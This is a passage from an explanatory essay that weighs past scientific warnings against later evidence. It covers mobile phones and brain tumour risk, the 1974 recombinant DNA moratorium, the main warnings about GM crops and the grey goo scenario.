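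The answers depend on memory. Patients may search their past for a cause, and a brain tumour or its treatment can impair memory. Faulty recall is most misleading when the supposed effect is small. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 patients and 50 out of 1,000 controls really were heavy phone users. If 19 of the other patients overestimate their calls enough to be counted as heavy users, and no control does, the odds ratio is 1.4 even though phones are harmless. The same tendency to exaggerate would raise a real tenfold risk, like the one Doll found among asbestos workers, only to about 10.6.

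Uneven participation causes a different error. According to *Validation of exposure assessment and assessment of recruitment methods*, a Finnish pilot study, healthy people without mobile phones have been less willing to take part. Suppose 60 percent of a population uses phones, and every patient takes part, but only 70 percent of healthy users and 50 percent of healthy non-users do. The controls then include too many phone users, so phone use would appear to protect against cancer, with an odds ratio of 0.71, even if it had no effect. Pooling studies doesn't remove errors like these if the studies share them.

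Researchers can also compare many tumour types, lengths of use and types of phone. If phones have no effect on tumour risk and a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one is statistically significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Early results from Interphone, a large international study, may be an example. Among the first seven countries to publish some of their own figures, Sweden found a raised risk of acoustic neuroma after ten years of phone use, and Germany found a raised risk of glioma. *Emerging aspects of mobile phone use* reports that the other countries did not reproduce either result.

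### How likely a significant finding is to be true

A finding is significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. People often take this to mean that the effect is 95 percent certain. The actual probability also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand:

PPV = πP / (πP + α(1 − π))

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a significant finding is true. The prior, π, is the probability before the study that the effect exists. The power, P, is the chance that the study detects the effect if it exists, and the threshold, α, is the chance of a significant result if it doesn't.

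Suppose researchers test 1,000 suspected causes of cancer, of which 50 are real (π = 0.05). With a power of 0.8 they detect 40 of the 50. With α = 0.05 they also get about 47 false positives from the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of their 87 or so significant findings are true, or about 46 percent. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Situation | Prior π | Power P | Chance of a false positive | PPV |
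|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 46% |
| Small study | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Plausible cause | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Biased study | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 12% |

Nobody knows the right prior for phones, and a physicist might put it well below 5 percent. Replication can make up for a low prior. If the 46 percent from the basic example becomes the prior for a second study of the same quality, another significant result raises the probability to 93 percent. But this holds only if the second study doesn't share the first one's errors. Two studies that both rely on patients' memories may agree only because the memories are wrong in the same way.

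### Interphone and the Swedish studies

Interphone began in 1999 in 13 countries, and its organisers aimed to recruit more than 7,000 people with brain tumours. The main results appeared in 2010 and 2011. There was no increase in risk for 95 percent of the people studied, and risk did not rise with years of use. But the 5 percent who reported the most time on calls, at least 1,640 hours in total, had a higher risk of glioma and acoustic neuroma.

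This group's answers were unreliable. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024) reports that heavy users had claimed more than four times as many hours on the phone as operators' records showed. Glioma patients also tended to overestimate their calls in the more distant past. In a later simulation, researchers assumed that phones had no effect but reproduced the errors people had made on the Interphone questionnaire, and the risk still appeared to rise among the heaviest users.

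In Sweden, Lennart Hardell and colleagues reported much larger risks, even for people who had made few calls and only recently bought a phone. Their results for cordless home phones are hard to explain by radiation. Each 100 hours of calls was associated with 1.3 percent higher odds of glioma for cordless phones and 1.1 percent for mobiles, although early mobiles emitted 10 to 100 times more power on average than cordless phones. Karipidis and colleagues think faulty recall is a plausible explanation.

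### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

In 2011 IARC, which had coordinated Interphone, classified radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It relied mainly on Interphone and on Hardell's studies. Most of its working group thought their results were consistent, but a minority disagreed.

IARC's four groups grade the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk:

| Group | Verdict | Typical grounds | Examples |
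|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong evidence of carcinogenic effects in exposed people | Asbestos; PFOA |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals | DDT |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals, or strong evidence of how the agent could act | Radiofrequency fields; PFOS |
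| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak for the other groups | Saccharin |

"Limited" evidence from studies of people means that a causal link is credible but that chance, bias or a third factor could also explain the association. For radio waves, the evidence from animals was also limited, and the evidence of a mechanism was weak. A 2B label is therefore compatible with zero risk. The label was a fair judgment of the studies IARC had in 2011, but people who took it to mean that phones cause a few cancers read too much into it.

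### Cohorts and national cancer rates

A cohort study avoids recall bias because researchers record phone use first and then see who falls ill. Danish researchers used national registers to compare mobile phone subscribers with everyone else, and British researchers followed a large group of women. Neither team found an association between phone use and brain tumours.

However, both lacked data on people's total call time, so they could not assess the heaviest users. In Denmark, a heavy user whose phone was in somebody else's name would count as unexposed, and such errors make a real risk look smaller. *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence*, which is more favourable to the warning, mentions a slight, non-significant excess of glioma among the male Danish subscribers.

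National cancer rates provide a check that doesn't rely on people's memories of their phone use or on records of phone contracts. If phones raised the risk of glioma by half after ten years and nearly everyone used one, the rate would eventually rise by nearly half. In the United States, rates of most brain tumours stayed stable from 2000 to 2021 while subscriptions grew to 361 million, more than the population. According to *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, rates were also stable for tumours in the temporal lobe and on the nerve where acoustic neuromas grow, the areas that absorb the most radiation. Benign tumours became slightly more common, probably because doctors ordered more brain scans and found meningiomas that had caused no symptoms.

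Karipidis and colleagues cite three simulation studies which found that the observed rates did not fit a risk increase of more than 50 percent after ten or more years of phone use. This is strong evidence against Hardell's larger figures, but not against a small effect or one limited to the heaviest users. If 5 percent of people had a 40 percent higher risk, the national rate would rise by only 2 percent, which nobody could distinguish from a rise caused by better diagnosis.

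### The American rats

In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported "clear evidence" that high exposure to radio waves was associated with cancer in male rats. The most striking tumours were malignant schwannomas of the heart, which grow from the cells that wrap nerves. Acoustic neuromas grow from the same kind of cell, so the result appeared to support the findings in people.

John Bucher, the senior scientist, added two cautions, quoted in Fox News' *Cellphone health risks are focus of new government study*. The animals absorbed radiation over their whole bodies, whereas people mostly absorb it near the phone. The animals also received higher doses, over longer periods, than people do.

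### COSMOS

Feychting and colleagues designed their study, COSMOS, to measure heavy phone use properly. Between 2007 and 2012 they recruited 264,574 adults in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom and asked them about their past phone use. They corrected the answers using three months of call records, which phone companies supplied for some participants.

In COSMOS, 149 participants developed glioma over about seven years. The estimated risk did not change with each extra 100 hours of calls (risk ratio 1.00, 95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.02). Among people who had used a phone for at least 15 years when they joined, the risk was 0.97 times that of people with less than ten years of use (0.62 to 1.52). Combining COSMOS with the Danish and British cohorts gave a risk ratio of 0.94 (0.84 to 1.04) for people who had first used a phone at least ten years earlier.

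COSMOS also helps explain Interphone's result for its heaviest users. If those users exaggerated fourfold, their 1,640 hours were really about 400, whereas a quarter of the COSMOS participants had made at least 1,062 hours of calls. Those participants' risk of glioma was 0.92 times that of the lightest half (confidence interval 0.58 to 1.44). For the top tenth, with at least 1,908 hours, it was 1.07 times, but with only 20 cases the interval runs from 0.62 to 1.86. COSMOS therefore suggests that Interphone's signal was a recall error, but does not exclude a moderate risk for the very heaviest users.

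Phone companies paid for part of the Swedish and Finnish research, under agreements that guaranteed the researchers' independence. The history of leaded petrol makes it reasonable to ask about such funding. But the tumour diagnoses came from national cancer registers, and stable cancer rates are consistent with the findings.

### Two reviews for the WHO

The WHO then had separate teams review the studies of people and of animals. Karipidis and colleagues reviewed the human studies, covering 63 papers with participants from 22 countries. Mobile phone users had 1.01 times the risk of glioma (0.89 to 1.13), and the figures for meningioma and acoustic neuroma were also close to 1. The figure for brain tumours in children and young adults was 1.06, but it came from only three studies and had a wide interval (0.74 to 1.51). The reviewers concluded, with moderate certainty, that phones probably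 don't increase the risk of any of these tumours.

In *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 animal studies. They found little or no evidence of cancer in most organs, but expressed "high" certainty that radio waves increase gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats. They warned that applying these findings to people is particularly complex, because nobody knows the mechanism or which measure of dose matters.

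A Spanish expert committee argued in February 2026 that the reviews don't contradict each other. Infosalus' *Una revisión de evidencia señala la falta de relación* reports that the committee saw a hazard in rats under laboratory conditions but no measurable risk in people. That reading is coherent, but the hazard in rats is itself disputed.

Belenki and colleagues, scientists at Germany's radiation protection office, objected that Mevissen's team had dropped its published plan to pool similar experiments, so they did the pooling themselves. ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) reports that they found odds ratios of 3.3 for glioma (interval 0.46 to 23.84) and 9.11 for heart schwannoma (1.51 to 54.84). They lowered the certainty of the evidence from high to low because the intervals were so wide, although their analysis still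 showed a statistically significant excess of heart tumours.

Mevissen and colleagues replied that results from different strains of rat shouldn't be combined, and that for rare cancers a positive experiment should outweigh a negative one. They have a point, since a small experiment can easily miss a rare tumour. But if a reviewer counts only positive results, new experiments can add false positives but never correct them. Two large rat studies published in 2026, one in Korea and one in Japan, showed no significant change in tumours.

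Karipidis works at ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, and one of his co-authors is from the German office, so neither agency is a neutral judge of the review. The Korean and Japanese results are stronger evidence than either agency's opinion of it.

### The dissenters' case

The critics' best argument is that two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses point to the same tumours. Heavy users in Interphone had more gliomas and acoustic neuromas, and male rats developed gliomas and schwannomas in experiments that didn't rely on people's memory of their phone use. In Interphone, the risks for heavy users were also higher in the temporal lobe and on the side of the head where people said they held the phone. Microwave News (2025) reports that Ron Melnick, who chairs an international commission on the biological effects of electromagnetic fields, called the evidence "now clear"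 after the animal review.

Critics also argue that the reassuring studies can't support the conclusions people draw from them. Moskowitz and colleagues called COSMOS "methodologically-flawed", and *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) concluded that the reviews "provide no assurance of safety". Random errors in measuring phone use tend to hide a real effect, as Feychting and colleagues acknowledge. COSMOS participants have also had much less time to develop tumours than the 40 years that mesothelioma usually takes to develop after exposure to asbestos.

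The argument about the side of the head is less convincing because researchers usually learned which side people held their phone on by asking patients who already knew where their tumour was. In some studies, a higher risk on the phone side came with a lower risk on the other side. Phones are unlikely to protect the far side of the brain, so patients had probably misremembered which side they used. An Interphone analysis that used only brain images found that gliomas were no closer to the ear in regular users than in non-users.

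The match between the rat and human findings would be the strongest evidence if both were secure, but COSMOS has weakened the human findings and the new rat studies have weakened the animal findings. A very slow effect remains possible, but handheld phones have been on sale for some 40 years, and a large effect that took 20 or 30 years should be starting to appear in cancer rates. People on both sides of the argument have personal stakes in it. Hardell's own studies are among those rated least credible in the human review, and he co-wrote a critique of that review with Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues, *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*.

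### What the agencies have done since

IARC's advisers made radio waves a high priority for re-evaluation in 2020–2024 and again in 2025–2029, but the label of 2011 still stands.

US officials have acted on phone radiation ahead of the evidence. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a study of electromagnetic radiation. The Food and Drug Administration took down web pages with what a spokesman called "old conclusions" about phones. Newsmax's *HHS to Launch Study on Cellphone Radiation Health Risks* (2026) reports that the National Cancer Institute did not change its position that the evidence so far suggests phones don't cause cancer. The Federal Communications Commission, which sets the exposure limits, also kept its reassurance online.

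Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the commission, told investors that courts would probably not uphold costly new rules given the current evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026). On 17 September HHS (2026) asked experts and the public to submit evidence on health effects. The department may learn something from the replies, but neither the request nor the missing web pages are evidence that phones cause cancer.

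### Is the jury still out?

Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones undecided in 2013. Under their own rules they might have to do so again, because the two WHO reviews appear to disagree. But "the jury is still out" no longer describes what scientists know about brain tumours. A warning that ordinary phone use would cause a large increase in brain cancer has turned out to be a false alarm. A small risk, or one limited to the heaviest users, is unproven and looks unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

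To rule out even a 10 percent increase in tumour risk among the heaviest tenth of users, COSMOS would need about 34 times as many cases, or roughly 60 million person-years of observation instead of 1.8 million. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. Even in a study that large, slight errors in recording calls or diagnosing tumours could create or hide an effect of this size.

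An effect that small could still matter. About 8 in 100,000 COSMOS participants developed glioma each year, so a 10 percent increase among a billion similar people would add about 8,000 cases a year.

Phones also change faster than researchers can follow their users. The long-term users in COSMOS had made most of their calls on 2G or older phones, which exposed the brain to far more radiation than 3G phones did. This is reassuring about later phones on the same frequencies, but Karipidis and colleagues expected to find no cancer studies of 5G phone users, because the technology was too new.

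## Genetically modified crops: warnings about a new kind of technology

The debate about mobile phones at least concerned a measured association, but the biologists who raised the alarm about genetic engineering in the 1970s had no measurements of harm. The technique was new and powerful, nobody could say what it would do, and some of the biologists thought that was reason enough to pause.

### The moratorium of 1974

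In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he put off further work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many of the people by then handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and weren't used to taking a microbiologist's precautions.

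By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, and the bacteria used them. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which might spread cancer among people. They wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would mean giving up some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had shown no comparable self-restraint since 1939, when physicists asked colleagues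 to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Most agreed to resume work, with precautions to match the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they had to work behind airlocks, shower on the way out and filter or burn the exhaust air. They still had to postpone a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

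The participants also wanted bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made this a rule for riskier experiments, requiring strains of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive in the environment. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so some 10,000 might still survive a spill, which helps explain the limit on volume.

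### Why officials relaxed the rules

Berg and his colleagues had said at Asilomar that many of the dangers might prove smaller than they suspected, and within a few years they did. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* proved very poor at colonising the human gut. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a random piece of animal DNA will rarely produce a working protein in a bacterium. Government scientists also ran a version of the experiment that people had feared, putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria hardly ever infected the mice, although the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH began to loosen its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice.

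When an alarm leads to precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have prevented one. But in this case officials dropped most of the precautions, biologists went on cloning genes in enormous numbers, and no known epidemic has resulted, so the fear about routine cloning was mistaken. Calling the 1974 letter a false alarm would be harsh, though, because Berg and his colleagues claimed only that the danger was possible and asked for time to check.

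The clean record also doesn't cover everything they worried about. In the United States, experiments that would give bacteria potent toxins or resistance to important drugs still need special approval. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a gene for an immune-system protein to mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice even though they had been vaccinated. As Berg had feared, a new gene can make a microbe more dangerous in ways its makers don't expect. In December 2024, 38 scientists issued a similar warning, asking colleagues not to create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones and might evade immune defences. Nobody has made such a bacterium, so the argument is still purely theoretical.

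### The warnings about crops, one by one

Farmers in the United States began growing genetically modified (GM) soybeans and maize in 1996. Nearly all the GM crops grown since then have one or both of two traits. Some survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. Others make a Bt toxin, an insect-killing protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The broadest review of the warnings is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), for which a committee examined almost 900 publications and heard 80 speakers. With later research added, the main warnings score as follows:

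| Warning | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GM food is toxic | Two alarming rat studies had serious flaws, and a larger one found no harm | False alarm for the crops on sale |
| GM food causes new allergies | Tests stopped one allergenic soybean; nobody confirmed a reaction to StarLink maize | Real hazard, no known victims |
| Bt pollen kills monarch butterflies | Toxic in the laboratory, but exposure in the field was low | False alarm as stated |
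| Genes spread to wild plants | They do, with little sign of damage so far | Right about the spread, unproven on harm |
| Insects become resistant to Bt toxins | 3 cases by 2005, 26 by 2020 | True warning |
| Weeds become resistant to glyphosate | Resistant populations in more than 50 species | True warning |
| Farmers come to depend on seed firms | Patents, mergers and dearer seed, but higher incomes for many growers | Partial vindication |

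### Toxicity: two rat studies

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes carried a gene for an insecticidal protein from snowdrops, and nobody sold them as food. His institute suspended him, which led many people to suspect a cover-up. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed his data in 1999 and judged the work too flawed to support any conclusion. One flaw was that the GM and ordinary potatoes contained different amounts of protein and starch, which could have caused the differences between the rats even if the inserted gene had no effect. *The Lancet* published part of the work that October, which used six rats in each group.

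Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist, and his colleagues published a more frightening study in 2012. They reported that rats which ate glyphosate-resistant maize or drank Roundup for up to two years died earlier and had more tumours, and photographs of the swollen animals spread around the world. But each group had only ten rats of each sex, and old rats of that strain often develop tumours anyway. If half of the females got tumours whatever they ate, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the nine treated groups of ten would have eight or more rats with tumours. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 because its editor considered the results inconclusive, though the editor had found no fraud. Another journal republished the study the following year.

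Researchers funded by the European Union later fed rats the same type of maize for two years, with 50 animals of each sex per group in the cancer test. They found no adverse effects.

Studies with small samples can miss real harm as easily as they can show harm that isn't there. The National Academies criticised the standard 90-day feeding tests for this reason. In one typical study, researchers could reliably detect a change in the rats' white blood cell count only if it reached about a quarter to a third. In another, researchers saw no meaningful difference between rats fed ordinary rice and rats fed rice with a gene for a known kidney bean toxin, but they did see effects when they added more of the toxin to the feed. The toxin in the rice may have been harmless, or the test may have been too weak to detect the harm, like the Bureau of Mines tests on leaded petrol.

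Evidence from far more animals and people is therefore more reassuring than most of the rat studies. American livestock went from eating no GM feed to eating mostly GM feed, and records from 1983 to 2011 show no decline in their health. Farm animals usually die too young to show an effect on lifespan, so data on people are useful too. Since 1996, there has been no obvious difference in the pattern of cancer rates between the United States and the United Kingdom, where people eat little GM food. These comparisons could miss a small or slow effect, but probably not a large one.

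### Allergy: a soybean and a taco shell

The worry about allergies had a better basis, because food allergens are mostly proteins and a new gene usually makes a new protein. In the 1990s, a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. When researchers tested the soybeans on blood serum from people allergic to Brazil nuts, the serum reacted. The company dropped the project because nobody could guarantee that the soybeans would stay out of human food.

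The toxin in StarLink, a Bt maize, broke down slowly in simulated stomach fluid, which is a warning sign for an allergen, so the EPA approved the maize for sale only as animal feed. In 2000 it turned up in taco shells, and its developer withdrew it. The Centers for Disease Control tested blood from 17 people who thought they had reacted to it and found no antibodies to the toxin. The regulators' mistake was to assume that farmers and millers could keep two kinds of maize apart. Since then, the EPA has approved Bt crops only if they can be approved for every use.

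The Brazil nut test worked because doctors already had patients with that allergy. No test reliably predicts an allergy to a protein that people have never eaten, and in 2016 nobody was monitoring for new allergies once GM foods were on sale. But breeders can also create hazards without genetic engineering. In the 1980s, Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

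### Monarch butterflies and wild plants

In 1999 entomologists at Cornell University fed monarch caterpillars leaves of milkweed, their only food, dusted with Bt maize pollen. Within four days 44 percent had died, while all those on leaves with ordinary pollen survived. Other teams then took measurements in fields and reported in 2001 that most Bt maize was unlikely to do much damage, because its pollen contained little toxin and little of it landed on milkweed. One variety had far more toxin in its pollen, but few farmers grew it and its makers were already withdrawing it. The National Academies recommend this kind of follow-up as a model for disputes about food safety.

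Monarchs did become much rarer, and GM crops may have contributed in another way. Farmers with glyphosate-resistant crops can spray whole fields with the herbicide, and this killed most of the milkweed that grew among the maize and soybeans of the Midwest. Scientists disagree about how much this mattered compared with bad weather, deaths on migration and logging in the Mexican forests where the butterflies spend the winter. As with acid rain and human health, the campaigners may have identified a real harm but mistaken its cause.

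Genes have also moved from GM crops into wild relatives, but the National Academies found no example in which this had harmed the environment. A possible exception came later, in 2021, when Mexican researchers reported that wild cotton carrying genes from GM cotton produced abnormal amounts of the nectar that attracts ants, which protect the plants from pests. This shows that a transferred gene can change how a wild plant lives, but not yet that it harms the population.

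### Resistance in insects and weeds

A poison that kills most of a pest population leaves the resistant survivors to breed. To slow the spread of resistance, American regulators made farmers plant refuges, areas of ordinary crops where susceptible insects can live. Refuges work best when an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive on a Bt plant.

Suppose one in 1,000 copies of the gene is the resistant version, so one insect in a million (0.001²) has two resistant copies. If farmers plant nothing but Bt crops, only those insects survive, and the whole next generation is resistant. If 5 percent of the area is a refuge, the few resistant survivors nearly always mate with susceptible insects, and their offspring have only one resistant copy and die on Bt plants. The frequency of the resistant version then rises only from 0.1 percent to 0.102 percent in a generation. But if a tenth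 of the insects with one resistant copy survive on Bt plants, the frequency nearly triples, to 0.29 percent.

The 2016 committee found damaging resistance in some places where farmers had planted Bt crops without such precautions. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues later reviewed the first 25 years of monitoring. Of the 73 cases they examined, 26 involved resistance that had made a Bt crop less effective by 2020, across 11 pest species in seven countries. In 30 others, the insects were as susceptible as ever. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, shows how much management matters. It became resistant in India, where few farmers planted refuges, but by 2018 a programme that combined Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths had eradicated it from cotton fields in the United States.

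In 1997, scientists at Monsanto argued that weeds were unlikely to become resistant to glyphosate, since farmers had used it for more than 20 years with hardly any sign of resistance. But for most of that time, farmers could not spray it over a growing crop without killing it. Once they had crops engineered to tolerate glyphosate, many farmers used it year after year and used little else. More than 50 weed species now have resistant populations. One of these, Palmer amaranth, can grow several centimetres a day and has forced some American cotton growers to weed by hand again. Seed firms responded with crops that also tolerate older herbicides, such as 2,4-D, but weeds may become resistant to those too.

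Neither herbicide-tolerant crops nor resistant weeds require genetic engineering. Breeders have produced herbicide-tolerant crops by conventional methods, and glyphosate-resistant ryegrass appeared in Australia in 1996, before GM crops could have caused it. The National Academies expect similar risks from the same trait however a breeder creates it. People who warned about resistance could reason from what the crops did and how farmers would use them. They also had precedents, including the mosquitoes that had evolved resistance to DDT by the 1950s. People who warned about toxic food mostly had only the novelty of the technique as a basis for their concern.

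### Farmers and seed firms

Farmers who buy patented seed usually have to agree not to save part of the harvest for planting. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled against an Indiana farmer who had grown patented soybeans from grain he bought at a local silo. According to the US Department of Agriculture, the price of seed for the main GM crops rose 463 percent between 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose 56 percent. Two companies now supply most of the country's maize and soybean seed.

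Part of the higher price pays for pest control that farmers used to buy separately. American maize growers were buying new seed every year long before GM crops, because hybrid maize does not breed true. Fred Gould, who chaired the 2016 committee, said that "farmers in general are gaining", according to Medical Xpress (2016). The National Academies add that small farmers will keep those gains only if they have access to credit, affordable fertiliser and markets. The people who predicted dependence were right, but most growers don't seem to be poorer as a result.

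### What critics and defenders say

The public argument was mostly about food safety. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 37 percent of American adults thought GM foods were generally safe to eat, compared with 88 percent of scientists. Of the warnings assessed here, the one about food safety was the least accurate, while the one about resistance, which mainly interested farmers and entomologists, came true.

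A chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume argued that regulators of GM crops were making the same mistake as with asbestos, by relying on tests too weak to find harm, and that "the early indications of harm are just emerging". The complaint about weak tests is fair, and the National Academies partly share it. The comparison with asbestos is less convincing. Inspectors found sick asbestos workers as soon as they looked properly, whereas several teams have looked for harm from GM food, and no confirmed case has emerged in the 13 years since the chapter was published.

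Others distrust the reviewers. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, accused the National Academies of taking money from biotechnology firms and using scientists who favoured GM crops, according to HealthDay's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016). No biotechnology firm appears among the funders of the 2016 report, which were two foundations, a charitable fund, the US Department of Agriculture and the Academy itself, though this doesn't show that every committee member was impartial. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, also accepted the finding on food safety. Its article *National Academy of Sciences report finds no food safety or human health impacts*, by Jaffe, called the report thorough and evidence-based.

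Defenders of GM crops can argue that resistance shouldn't count against genetic engineering, because every pesticide breeds it. They're right about the cause, but farmers bought these crops as a package with the herbicide, and those who warned about the package were correct. The defenders' predictions have a mixed record too. Bt crops reduced losses to insects, and there is some evidence that they reduced insecticide poisonings. But the 2016 committee found no sign that GM crops had changed how fast American yields were rising.

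The committee also refused to judge genetic engineering as a whole, because only two engineered traits were in wide commercial use. A crop with an altered metabolism could have quite different effects. The false alarm about toxicity in particular crops therefore does not guarantee that all later ones will be safe.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 committee recommended that governments regulate the plant rather than the process that produced it. Newer techniques also make rules about the process hard to enforce. Gene editing with CRISPR can change a single letter of a plant's DNA, but breeders can get the same change by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and selecting the right mutant. Most countries regard that method as conventional breeding. The European Union's 2001 law defined GM organisms by how they were made, and in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law applied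 to gene-edited plants too.

The EU has now partly changed course. The European Commission reports that Parliament and the member states adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until it applies on 17 July 2028. The regulation creates two categories of plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and officials will treat them much like ordinary plants after verifying this. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

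Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot qualify for NGT-1, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). These two traits led to the resistance problem, so excluding them fits the track record of the warnings better than a rule based only on the technique would.

The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that bags of NGT-1 seed must carry a label, that organic farmers may not use NGT-1 or NGT-2 plants, and that member states can still ban growing NGT-2 plants. Companies can patent edited plants, but they must disclose the relevant patents they know of and say whether they will license their own on fair terms. Mondaq's *Agritech Thymes* points out that officials won't check whether this information is accurate. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier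 and Pezzotti (2026) regret that there is still no such route for edited farm animals or microbes.

Other countries have loosened or tightened their rules. In November 2025, England made it simpler to bring gene-edited plants to market. In the United States, a federal court struck down the Department of Agriculture's looser rules in December 2024, restoring the older ones. Mexico added a ban on planting GM maize to its constitution in March 2025.

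### Grey goo

Biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA on mice because they already had the technique, but nobody could test the fear of "grey goo" because it concerned machines that didn't exist. In "Engines of Creation" (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, in ten hours. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth within two days if they didn't run out of raw material first. An escaped assembler that could feed on living things might turn the biosphere into a mass of copies of itself.

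The idea reached a wide public in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up research on such technologies. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied to Drexler that assemblers couldn't work. The "fingers" of such a machine would be made of atoms, he said, so they would be too fat to fit where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers and would hold reactive molecules in position, somewhat as enzymes do. Neither could prove the other wrong because there was no machine to test.

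In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering told the British government that they had seen no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. The same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular factories wouldn't need free-roaming replicators, so a runaway accident was unlikely, though somebody might build such a replicator on purpose. In about 2005, campaigners at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology still thought molecular manufacturing could arrive within ten years. Chemists have since built simple molecular motors and folded DNA into tiny devices, but no machine comes close to Drexler's assembler.

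The forecast was wrong about timing, and preventive action doesn't explain the error, because governments never banned the research. No one has been able to test whether assemblers would be dangerous, so the alarm has faded without anyone refuting it. The experts of 2004 were more worried about ordinary nanoparticles, which factories were already making and workers might inhale. In 2008, researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, and the abdominal lining reacted much as it does to asbestos. In 2014, IARC classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

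## Famine, scarcity, lost jobs and new media: warnings that depend on how people respond

Drexler's calculation about assemblers assumed that nothing would interrupt their doubling. Forecasts of famine, exhausted mines and mass unemployment often extend a trend in the same way, but these trends depend on people's behavior, which changes with circumstances. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, and miners dig ore that was previously unprofitable. Inventors and governments respond too. Chlorine's reactions with ozone don't depend on how people behave, which helps explain why the basic theory of ozone loss held up for decades while some forecasts about food and metals failed within ten years.

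### Ehrlich's famines

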